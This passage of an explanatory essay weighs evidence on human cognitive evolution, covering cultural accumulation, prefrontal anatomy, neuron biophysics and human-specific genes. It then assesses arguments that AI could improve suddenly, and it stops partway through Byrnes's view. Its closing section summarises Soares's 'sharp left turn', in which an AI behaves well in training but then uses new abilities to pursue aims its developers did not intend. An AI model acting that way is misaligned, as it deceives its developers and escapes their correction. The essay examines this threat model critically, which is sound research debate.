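Much of that jump comes from how the model works. If a share $r$ of events are losses and the rest are gains, the number of skills grows by at most $1 - 2r$ per event. At $r = 0.5$ that is zero, and at $r = 0.4$ it is 0.2, or up to 1,000 skills over 5,000 events. Lewis and Laland got similar results when they let the four rates vary independently, so accurate copying probably matters most in models of this kind. But they note that nobody has measured how accurately different species copy, so we do not know whether our ancestors crossed such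 a threshold, or how quickly. Enquist and colleagues think even humans rarely reach $p = 0.9$ in a single act of copying.

Skills also differ in difficulty. People might have copied fishing reliably long before they could copy house-building, so the number of surviving skills could grow smoothly even if each one took hold abruptly. To see this, suppose that a skill has $k$ steps, that a learner gets each step right with probability $q$, and that one mistake ruins the whole. Then $p = q^k$. With two people to learn from, the skill survives if $q^k$ is greater than one half, which means that

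$$k < \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln q}.$$

The longest skill that can survive has 6 steps if $q$ is 0.90, 13 if it is 0.95 and 68 if it is 0.99. The limit rises faster as $q$ increases, but without a sudden jump. On these assumptions, raising $q$ from about 0.91 to 0.96 would be enough to take stone toolmaking from its maximum of 7 steps 600,000 years ago to its later maximum of 18.

The growth would be less smooth if many skills depended on the same one. People who cannot reliably make fire cannot cook or harden a spear, so mastering one hard skill could make several others possible at once. Whether better copying produces a jump therefore depends on how skills are related, as well as on the formula for a single chain.

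### Old brains and new technology

Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and modern science a few centuries old. Brains had stopped growing before either appeared, so larger brains cannot explain them, but accumulated knowledge can. In Lewis and Laland's model, if a group with more skills also produces new ones faster, its skills can grow exponentially. This growth would be barely noticeable for a very long time and then very rapid.

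This is good evidence that a human brain is not enough to produce advanced technology, but it does not show that the brain was unnecessary. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years without beginning to farm. The long delay helps explain why people today live differently from people 100,000 years ago, but not why chimpanzees never began to develop advanced technology.

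Culture may not explain the whole delay either. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and unstable for farming. After the climate settled, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently, which suggests that they already had the necessary abilities.

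Brains were growing long before stone tools became much more complicated, which is a problem for Henrich's claim that culture drove the growth. Defenders of the claim can answer that knowledge of plants, hunting and fire leaves few traces. Lewis and Laland note that many archaeologists believe *Homo erectus*, which made hand axes from about 1.8 million years ago, already relied on accumulated knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that the crucial social skills had evolved by then. If they are right, something else started the growth in brain size and culture contributed later.

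### The dispute over Tasmania

If technology depends on accumulated knowledge, a group could lose technology without any change in its members' brains. Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that Aboriginal Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish but had stopped doing both by roughly 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland.

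In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich explains this by the size of the population. He assumes that everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, by an amount that depends on a constant $\alpha$, but their results vary by an amount $\beta$, so a few do better than the person they copied. In a population of $N$ learners, average skill changes each generation by about

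$$-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N).$$

A larger population has a better chance of containing someone who surpasses the old master. Maintaining the skill takes about 620 people when $\alpha$ is 7 times $\beta$, and about 4,600 when it is 9 times $\beta$. A population that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours should therefore lose its hardest skills first and keep the easy ones.

Dwight Read disputes this in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argues that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on how hard and risky it is to get food where they live, and that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for their island. The Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food was better, not because they forgot how. Krist Vaesen and colleagues add in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that people in small societies often do not copy the most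 skilled person. They also say that most studies of hunter-gatherers find no link between population size and the complexity of tools.

Studies of Pacific islands support Henrich more. According to Harvard Magazine, larger and more populous islands had more sophisticated tools for fishing and gathering food from the sea. Tasmania, though, is a single case, and the effects of isolation, population and environment there are hard to separate. The model shows how people could lose skills they still needed, but the archaeology does not establish that the Tasmanians did.

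### What other animals accumulate

Several recent findings challenge the view, held by many researchers, that only humans have cumulative culture. Some older cases already looked like cumulative culture in other animals. For example, in 1953, a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade, macaques were washing them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste.

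Sceptics replied that each individual might have been able to work out such a trick alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024). For three months, two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees had a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it, but none succeeded. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the solution.

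Bumblebees can do something similar. Alice Bridges and colleagues report in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) that bees did not discover on their own how to open a two-step box that gave a reward only after the second step. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. About a third of the bees that observed these demonstrators learned both steps without ever receiving that extra reward. So an animal does not need a large brain to learn from others something it could not invent.

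Both experiments test a requirement for cumulative culture rather than cumulative culture itself, because humans supplied the invention and the animals did not improve it. Evidence from the wild is more direct but harder to interpret. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared chimpanzees' behaviour with genetic traces of migration between populations and concluded that contact between groups had helped a few complex tool-using traditions develop in steps. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* still describes the evidence for cumulative culture in animals as limited and contested.

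Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that neither cumulative culture nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. They think human culture is distinctive because it can keep expanding. As The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains, animal cultures affect a few crucial behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures cover an ever-growing range, from clothing to storytelling.

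This fits the evidence better than a claim that only humans accumulate culture, but it doesn't explain why human culture keeps expanding. Lewis and Laland's simulations suggest one possible explanation. In two sets of runs with the same rate of skill loss, the number of skills levelled off at fewer than 80 when groups mostly invented simple skills from scratch, but climbed into the hundreds and kept rising when they more often combined and modified existing ones. If chimpanzees are poor at combining what they know, more accurate copying would make their traditions last longer but wouldn't make them keep expanding.

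## Specialised circuits, human-specific genes and the prefrontal cortex

Combining ideas depends on planning and on keeping several things in mind at once. Neuroscientists associate both abilities with the prefrontal cortex, so it is the natural place to look for something humans have and other apes lack. If it grew out of proportion to the rest of the brain during human evolution, or if its connections changed, the human brain is more than an enlarged ape brain. Other researchers look for the difference in individual neurons or in genes found only in humans.

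### The size of the prefrontal cortex

In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared eight primate species, including humans. They found that humans and other primates have about 8% of their cortical neurons in the prefrontal region, and concluded that the human prefrontal cortex stands out only for its absolute number of neurons.

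Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) came to a different conclusion in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, using brain scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. They measured grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons, and white matter, the long-distance fibres underneath. The prefrontal share of grey matter was 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques. For white matter, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.4.

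Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. Gabi and colleagues counted everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. This boundary is easy to find, but it doesn't follow the borders between cortical areas. Donahue and colleagues based their boundaries on the structure of the tissue. Layer 4 of the cortex is full of small neurons in most of the prefrontal cortex but hard to make out in the motor areas behind it. Their conservative boundary includes areas where layer 4 is at least faintly visible. Their liberal boundary adds nearby areas that seem to serve thought rather than movement, but they could not draw it for chimpanzees because too little is known about what those areas do in that species.

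These are the prefrontal shares they found with each boundary:

| Tissue and boundary | Humans | Chimpanzees | Macaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter, corpus callosum | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Grey matter, conservative | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Grey matter, liberal | 26% | not measured | 14% |
| White matter, corpus callosum | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Gabi's boundary for the prefrontal cortex is at the front of the corpus callosum. The human prefrontal cortex extends further behind that point than an ape's does, so the boundary leaves out more of it. With that boundary, humans have almost no lead over chimpanzees in grey matter. But the white-matter figures use the same boundary, so it cannot explain the disagreement about white matter.

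The two groups also measured different things, volume and number of neurons. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that the prefrontal region makes up 10% of the cortex's grey matter by mass but has only 7.6% of its neurons. A region can therefore gain volume without gaining a larger share of the neurons. Donahue and colleagues think part of the extra volume consists of synapses and the branches that carry them, which a neuron count would miss.

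Gabi and colleagues examined one hemisphere from one brain per species and included no great apes other than humans. Their study is good evidence that humans and monkeys have similar shares of prefrontal neurons, but it does not directly compare humans with chimpanzees.

Even if Donahue and colleagues are right, most of the growth in the prefrontal cortex came from the enlargement of the whole cortex. In their scans, humans have 3.8 times as much cortical grey matter as chimpanzees. If the prefrontal cortex had grown only in proportion, it would have gone from the chimpanzee's 23 cubic centimetres to 89. It measures 105 by the conservative boundary, so general enlargement accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the two species.

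### Is the human share larger than expected?

A larger prefrontal share would not by itself be a special human feature, because in primates this share tends to rise as the cortex grows. If $P$ is the volume of the prefrontal cortex and $C$ is that of the whole cortex, the relationship is roughly

$$P = cC^{a},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $a$ is greater than 1. Between macaques and chimpanzees, Donahue's figures give an $a$ of about 1.22. Extending that line to a cortex of human size predicts a prefrontal cortex of about 119 cubic centimetres, somewhat more than the 105 they measured. Two species make a flimsy trend line, and Donahue and colleagues warn that even three are too few to show whether humans are exceptional. But their data are compatible with a human prefrontal cortex that is simply what a very large primate cortex comes with.

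In *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, Barton and Venditti (2013) analysed five sets of data using methods that account for how closely species are related. They found that human frontal regions are as large as one would expect from the size of the rest of the brain. Relative frontal size did not change unusually fast on the evolutionary branch leading to humans, and it changed faster on some other branches. They recommend looking for the source of human abilities in networks that span the brain.

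Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, disagree. They reject the corpus callosum boundary, and they compare the prefrontal cortex with particular areas that work with it rather than with the whole cortex. The date of the expansion depends on the comparison:

- Relative to the frontal motor areas, the prefrontal cortex expanded in the ancestors of all apes, 30 to 19 million years ago.
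- Relative to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, it expanded in the ancestors of the great apes, about 19 to 15 million years ago, and again in the human line.
- Relative to other association areas, which combine information from several sources, it expanded in the human line.

The comparison with the visual cortex is open to question, because almost any other part of the human cortex will look enlarged next to it. The human primary visual cortex is only about 60% as large as expected for a primate brain of human size, according to *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans* (Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer, 2005). When Smaers and colleagues compared prefrontal grey matter with the rest of the cortex instead, the excess fell just short of statistical significance in one of their two datasets, though they say that this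 dataset underestimates human expansion. The excess was clear in the other dataset, which the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann compiled in the early twentieth century. It covers nine species, and the chimpanzee is its only great ape apart from humans.

A 2022 review, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, still describes the question as open. If Smaers and colleagues are right that much of the expansion began with the great apes, chimpanzees inherited that part too. It therefore could not explain why humans differ from chimpanzees, though it could help explain why apes differ from monkeys.

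Total size can also hide a change in one small area. Brodmann area 44 is part of Broca's area, which is important for speech. *Morphological evolution of language-relevant brain areas* (2023) found that area 44 had grown 1.64 times as much as the cortex overall on the left side and 1.29 times as much on the right. In chimpanzees, area 44 is the same size on both sides. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) reports particular growth at the very front of the brain, in an upper prefrontal region, and around Broca's area.

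A fold of cortex next to Broca's area is better evidence of reorganisation, because it does not seem to depend on brain size. *The relevance of the unique anatomy of the human prefrontal operculum* (2023) describes the fold as fully formed in humans, partly formed in chimpanzees and absent in many monkeys. Chimpanzees with the most human-like version also have better control of the face and voice. Casts of the inside of fossil skulls show the fold in some small-brained members of our genus, including *Homo naledi*, but not in *Australopithecus*. But this is a change in the brain's shape, and nobody knows what change in connections went with it.

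### White matter and long-distance connections

The evidence that the human prefrontal cortex is unusual is stronger for white matter than for grey. Schoenemann and colleagues scanned 46 brains from 11 primate species, including 12 people, and used the other ten species to predict the human values. Human prefrontal grey matter was 3% below the prediction, but white matter was 41% above it. The white matter excess ranged from 9% to 79% among individual people. The average excess was only just significant on a lenient test, and the share of white matter that is prefrontal did not differ reliably between humans and the two gorillas in the sample.

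Donahue's later scans also suggest that humans have unusually large amounts of prefrontal white matter. Extending the line from macaques to chimpanzees predicts about 41 cubic centimetres in humans, but the measured volume is 52, about a quarter more. The same crude method makes human grey matter look ordinary.

Barton and Venditti think that claims of extra frontal white matter in humans are mistaken, and Gabi and colleagues also found nothing unusual. But Gabi and colleagues measured only one human brain, and according to Donahue and colleagues, just 5.5% of its white matter was in the prefrontal region. Using almost the same boundary for that region, Schoenemann's scans of 12 people averaged 11% and Donahue's scans of 60 averaged 12%. The scans deserve more weight, although the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

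More white matter need not mean more connections. Donahue and colleagues list several things that could produce it:

- more fibres arriving from distant parts of the brain
- more fibres that leave one part of the prefrontal cortex and end in another
- thicker fibres, which carry signals faster
- fibres that branch more

Another kind of scan traces nerve fibres by measuring how water moves along them. Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues used it to compare 57 people with 20 chimpanzees in *Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain compared with chimpanzees* (2019). The connections they found only in humans mostly joined association areas in the temporal, parietal and lower frontal cortex, and some belonged to routes important for language.

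The best-known of these routes is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle that curves from the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe. James Rilling and colleagues found in *The evolution of the arcuate fasciculus revealed with comparative DTI* (2008) that it reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. This is the clearest candidate for an architectural change relevant to language. But chimpanzees have a smaller version, and diffusion scans can miss thin bundles or follow the wrong path where fibres cross. Part of the difference may also come from learning to speak and read, which changes white matter.

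### Are human neurons different?

Researchers can study living human neurons because surgeons sometimes remove healthy cortex to reach a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, recorded electrical signals in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Human dendrites were longer than those of rats and had a lower density of ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross the membrane. Signals from distant branches therefore fade more on their way to the cell body, and the branches work more independently of one another.

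Some of the same researchers then compared ten mammals, from a tiny shrew to humans. *Beyond scaling* (2026) explains the rule they found. A large neuron has less surface for its volume than a small one, but a higher density of channels in its membrane compensates for this, so the total capacity to carry current in a given volume of cortex stays the same. Nine species followed the rule, but human neurons had far fewer channels than it predicts. Mark Harnett, who led the study, told Medical Xpress (2021) that humans may have escaped a limit on the size of the cortex by using less energy per unit of volume. He did not yet know where the saved energy goes.

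*Beyond scaling* treats the human exception as evidence that brains reorganise as well as grow. This could be right, but according to MIT News, the only other primates in the study were marmosets and macaques, so it doesn't show whether chimpanzees also break the rule. If they do, the exception can't explain the gap between them and us.

Several groups have asked what human neurons could compute that simpler ones cannot. Much of this work concerns the exclusive-or function, or XOR, whose output is "on" if exactly one of two inputs is on. A simple model neuron gives its inputs weights $a$ and $b$ and fires if their sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To compute XOR it would have to meet these conditions:

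1. It stays silent without input, so $\theta \geq 0$.
2. It fires for either input alone, so $a > \theta$ and $b > \theta$.
3. It stays silent for both together, so $a + b \leq \theta$.

The first two conditions imply that $a + b > 2\theta \geq \theta$, which contradicts the third. An artificial network therefore needs at least two layers of such units to compute XOR.

A single human neuron may be able to respond to either of two inputs but not to both. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings in which human dendrites produced a calcium-based signal that was strongest when the input just reached the threshold and weaker when the input was larger. Comparable rat neurons lack this signal. In a computer model, a dendrite with this property responds to either input but not to both.

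Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated three human neurons of different shapes. All three could perform something like XOR when the signals arrived at scattered times, but not when they arrived together. The neuron's shape made little difference. If that is right, the long branches of human neurons are not what makes XOR possible, and the important question is whether ape neurons produce the same calcium signal. There is no evidence yet that people's brains use this ability when they think.

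Other models suggest that human neurons are more powerful in general. In one model that Shapira and colleagues review, about 25 parts of a human neuron can each produce a local signal at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. A formula based on these parts and the number of synapses gives the human neuron about ten times the memory capacity of the rat neuron. Artificial networks of a given size are also worse at imitating a human neuron than a rat one, which suggests the human neuron does something more complicated.

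*Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how the shape of neurons affects the networks they form. The human temporal cortex has about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, while the mouse's has 137,600. Kanari and colleagues placed digital reconstructions of real neurons at these densities and connected them where their branches nearly touched, keeping the overall density of connections the same in both networks. They then looked for groups in which every neuron connects to every other, with all the connections running in a consistent direction. The largest such groups had 13 neurons in the human network and 10 in the mouse network. The dense branching near the cell bodies of human neurons could explain the difference, but the number and size of the neurons could not. The real connections in either species may differ from those in these networks, because Kanari and colleagues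 chose at random among the places where branches nearly touched.

Nearly all of this work compares humans with rats or mice, whose lineage split from ours more than ten times as long ago as the chimpanzee lineage did. There is little evidence from closer relatives. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* reviews one study that found more complex dendrites in humans than in chimpanzees. But *Basal Dendritic Morphology of Cortical Pyramidal Neurons in Williams Syndrome* reports that prefrontal neurons have unusually complex dendrites in several primates, including chimpanzees, so at least that pattern is older than the human lineage.

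Large, branching neurons are not a reliable sign of intelligence either. *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched* (Elston and Manger, 2014) reports that some African rodents have bigger, more branched neurons in the primary visual cortex than primates do.

Other traits that seem peculiar to humans follow from brain size. Sherwood, Stimpson and colleagues counted glia, the cells that feed and support neurons, in 18 primate species (*Evolution of increased glia–neuron ratios in the human frontal cortex*, 2006). In one prefrontal area, humans had 1.65 glia per neuron and chimpanzees had 1.20. But primates with bigger brains generally have more glia per neuron, and the human figure was within about 5% of what brain size predicts.

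### Genes found only in humans

Genes can show whether evolution changed the number of neurons, the timing of their development or their connections. Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which divide many times before birth. Pasko Rakic argued in *A small step for the cell, a giant leap for mankind* (1995) that each extra round in which all the progenitors double would double the eventual number of neurons. If humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, one extra round would be enough to produce the difference.

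Four genes have received much of the attention:

| Gene | Genetic change | Main effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | Partial copy of an older gene, about 5 million years ago | More progenitors, so more neurons |
| NOTCH2NL | Copies that became active about 3 to 4 million years ago | Later development of neurons from progenitors, so more neurons in the end |
| SRGAP2C | Partial copy of an older gene, about 2.4 million years ago | Slower maturing of synapses and more connections |
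| TKTL1 | One changed amino acid (a building block of a protein), after our line split from the Neanderthals' | More progenitors, but disputed |

In *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (2015), Marta Florio and colleagues expressed ARHGAP11B in mouse embryos. The number of progenitors rose, and in about half the cases the normally smooth mouse cortex began to fold. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset* (2020), Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets. The fetuses had a larger and more folded cortex. The team ended the pregnancies before birth, so the study could not test the gene's effect on the monkeys' intelligence.

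Jan Fischer and colleagues did an experiment closer to the human case in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (2022), using small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, called organoids. Adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids increased the number of basal progenitors, and blocking it in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level. The gene therefore seems necessary for a human number of basal progenitors, at least at the early stages of development that organoids reproduce.

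Two groups described the NOTCH2NL genes in 2018. Ian Fiddes and colleagues, in *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Affect Notch Signaling and Cortical Neurogenesis*, deleted the genes from human organoids and found that progenitors turned into neurons too early. Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues, in *Human-Specific NOTCH2NL Genes Expand Cortical Neurogenesis through Delta/Notch Regulation*, found that adding one of them kept progenitors dividing for longer. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 around these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, though other genes in that stretch may be partly responsible.

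SRGAP2C is the best candidate for a gene that changed the brain's wiring. It is a copy of the gene SRGAP2, and its protein blocks the SRGAP2 protein, which normally speeds up the maturing of synapses. *Inhibition of SRGAP2 Function by Its Human-Specific Paralogs Induces Neoteny during Spine Maturation* (Charrier et al., 2012) found that mouse neurons with the human gene grew more of the small bumps on which synapses form, and that these bumps took longer to mature. *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (Schmidt et al., 2021) found that in mice with the gene, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more connections from other cortical neurons, both near and far. The mice were also better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

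The gene also seems to slow development in human neurons. Baptiste Libé-Philippot and colleagues reported in *Synaptic neoteny of human cortical neurons requires species-specific balancing of SRGAP2-SYNGAP1 cross-inhibition* (2024) that human neurons in a mouse brain matured much faster after the team suppressed the gene's human-specific copies. Smaers and colleagues cite evidence of the same delay in whole brains, where genes for building synapses in the prefrontal cortex are most active at about age five in humans but within a few months of birth in chimpanzees. A genetic change like this might have strengthened the feedback loop between culture and brains by lengthening childhood learning.

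The case for TKTL1 is weaker. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals* (2022), Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the modern protein with the Neanderthal version, which differs by one amino acid. The modern version produced more progenitors in mice and ferrets, and human organoids with the older version made fewer neurons. But Roberto Herai and colleagues noted in a 2023 comment that some people alive today carry the older version. Pinson and colleagues replied that they already knew this, and that whether the change affects the adult brain is a separate question. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it undercuts the suggestion that the gene made modern humans cleverer than Neanderthals. A change that Neanderthals lacked also cannot explain why early humans were already so different from chimpanzees.

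Daniela Soto and colleagues identified more candidate genes in *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution* (2025). They used a complete human genome to find 213 gene families that gained copies in the human lineage. Tests in zebrafish suggested that one of the genes, GPR89B, makes the brain bigger and that another, FRMPD2B, alters signalling at synapses.

In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (2025), Jing Liu and colleagues studied HARE5, a regulatory switch that controls how active a nearby gene is. Mice with the human version had a larger cortex with more neurons, and activity in different regions of the cortex was more independent. Four changed DNA letters made the human switch stronger than the chimpanzee one.

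Most of these findings favour the view that humans have more of the same circuitry over the view that they have a new circuit. ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and HARE5 mainly add neurons. SRGAP2C changes the wiring, but apparently in much the same way throughout the cortex. None of them builds a separate brain structure for grammar or planning. However, genes that change the size of an embryo's brain are much easier to detect than genes that redirect a particular bundle of fibres, so the list may be biased towards scale.

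### How much genetic change there was

In *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (2005), the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium reported about 35 million single-base differences between human and chimpanzee genomes, a little over 1% of the DNA that could be lined up, and about 5 million insertions and deletions. Roughly half of these changes happened in the human line. Yoo and colleagues found larger differences using complete genomes. At least an eighth of one ape's genome does not line up one-to-one with another's, mostly because of repeated, missing or rearranged stretches.

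One can estimate how much information the single-base changes contain. If $n$ of $N$ bases changed, and each could have changed to any of three others, the number of bits needed to specify the changes is at most

$$\log_2\binom{N}{n} + n\log_2 3.$$

Specifying 17.5 million changes among 3 billion bases takes about 180 million bits, or 23 megabytes. Copying a gene adds many bases but little information, because a short instruction can describe the copy.

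This is far too little to specify human wiring connection by connection. It amounts to about one bit for every 90 neurons in the human cortex, and each neuron has thousands of synapses. The changes must have worked through general rules, such as how long progenitors divide, which chemical signals growing fibres follow and how quickly synapses mature. Experience could then determine the details.

Even 23 megabytes greatly overstates the useful change, because most changes in DNA have no effect. According to the consortium, only about one amino acid has changed in a typical protein in the human line, which makes roughly 20,000 changes across some 20,000 genes for proteins. Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson had already argued in *Evolution at Two Levels in Humans and Chimpanzees* (1975) that the two species' proteins are too similar to explain their differences, and that the important changes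 probably affect when and where genes are active.

In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that natural selection can replace one version of a gene with a better one throughout a population about every 300 generations, because each replacement requires many individuals to die or fail to reproduce. Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years, which would allow only about 800 replacements. Most geneticists now think this limit is too strict, since selection can favour individuals with good combinations of many genes at once. The true number could be in the thousands or more, and only some of the changes would have affected the brain.

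The number of changed DNA bases is a poor guide to how complicated the result is, so it can't show that a few simple changes in design turned an ape into a human. Some people are born with an extra finger or thumb because of one changed base in a switch that controls a gene in the developing limb. The extra digit can have bones, joints and a nail, because the changed base activates a developmental program that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

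ARHGAP11B worked in a similar way. Florio and colleagues found in *A single splice site mutation in human-specific ARHGAP11B causes basal progenitor amplification* (2016) that the gene's effect depends on a single base change, which removes a short piece of its messenger RNA and gives the protein a new ending. But the change was useful only because a spare copy of the gene already existed and the animal's cortex could support and connect the extra neurons. In a different brain, the same change might have done nothing or caused harm.

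A small change can still be hard for evolution to find. If 10,000 children were born in each generation, with about 60 new mutations each, more than 140 billion mutations arose in the human line after the split, or nearly 50 for every base in the genome. The genome shows which mutations survived, but not how many failed.

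## The argument from human evolution to sudden gains in AI

Few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, yet only humans have built power stations. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small improvement in a mind's design can greatly increase its abilities, and that AI may therefore improve very suddenly. He debated the argument with Paul Christiano, who holds that AI will improve quickly but smoothly, in a long written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

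### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human and chimpanzee lines split only a few million years ago. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not many at a time, so it cannot have changed the brain's design very much since then.
2. Humans can nevertheless do a vast range of things that chimpanzees cannot, including many, such as nuclear physics, that played no part in their evolution.
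3. The main reason is that human brains work better, not just that humans are numerous and share what they know.
4. So some small changes in the design of a mind bring large gains in many subjects at once.
5. AI developers may well come upon such a change before older methods have delivered most of its benefits.
6. So AI may leap forward suddenly.

Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Human brains evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people, but they turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering.

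*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes the human brain to be about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but attributes most of the gap in intelligence to better algorithms, the procedures by which a brain learns and thinks. It argues that an organ can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner. Herculano-Houzel has a good alternative explanation for the delay, which is that our ancestors could not feed a larger brain until they learned to cook. If so, the delay is evidence about their diet rather than their algorithms.

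Yudkowsky also draws a subtler argument from the growth of the brain. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with less energy, and further thinking were of little use, evolution would favor a smaller brain. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that improvements in their algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

A simple model helps to test this inference. Let a brain of size $S$ do $aS$ units of thinking, where $a$ is its efficiency. Let the benefit to the animal be $\sqrt{aS}$ and the cost of feeding the brain be $cS$. The best size is then

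$$S = \frac{a}{4c^2}.$$

Doubling the efficiency doubles the best brain size. If the benefit stopped after a fixed amount of thinking $W$, the best size would be $W/a$, and doubling the efficiency would halve it. The growth of hominin brains is therefore good evidence that more thinking remained beneficial. But in the first version, halving the effort needed to get food quadruples the best size with no change in the algorithms. Culture could have had a similar effect by giving brains more useful information to store. So brains could have grown without any improvement in their design.

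Yudkowsky also sees no sign that gains in intelligence became increasingly difficult for evolution to produce. Evolution did not take ten times as long over each successive improvement or need a brain a hundred times larger. He admits that this is hard to quantify. He also notes that the evidence is biased, because nobody is there to notice on planets where intelligence never evolved. The appearance of humans on Earth therefore doesn't show that the step was easy to find.

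Yudkowsky expects a further acceleration once AI can improve its own design. If each improvement leads to $k$ more on average, one improvement eventually produces a total of $1/(1-k)$ when $k$ is below 1, and there is no limit when $k$ is 1 or more. Raising $k$ from 0.999 to 1.001 therefore changes the total from 1,000 to unlimited. He compares crossing this threshold to a nuclear reactor's chain reaction becoming self-sustaining. But at 1.001 the rate of improvement takes about 700 rounds to double, so whether the acceleration would seem sudden depends on how long a round takes. Human evolution offers little evidence about this, because humans have never redesigned their own brains.

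### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what such a leap would mean for safety. He predicts that some AI system will begin to do well in subjects far from anything in its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

Soares expects the system's good behaviour to fail at the same point. Evolution selected apes for having many descendants, and so gave them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires rather than making reproduction their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Similarly, an AI might learn to behave well in training without acquiring the aims its developers intended, and then use its new abilities to pursue other aims. Soares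 says this doesn't depend on self-improvement, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds.

Soares's evidence that the human jump was abrupt comes from measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, on which humans with machines far exceed every other animal. But people surpassed birds in the air only in the past few centuries, at least 200,000 years after anatomically modern humans appeared, and without a new kind of brain. These measures show that accumulated knowledge can have sudden effects, but they don't show that a new mind was suddenly more capable. Soares could reply that chimpanzees would never have built an aircraft, however long they had. That is probably true, but it means that the jump required a human brain, and something else must explain when it happened.

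### A simple algorithm still to be found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, has a more specific idea of what developers might discover. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. ("Foom" is an informal word for an AI's sudden rise to overwhelming ability.)

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to its design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what a cortex does. At least one very powerful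 learning algorithm therefore remains undiscovered.

He thinks that once developers find it, progress will be extremely fast. His guesses are:

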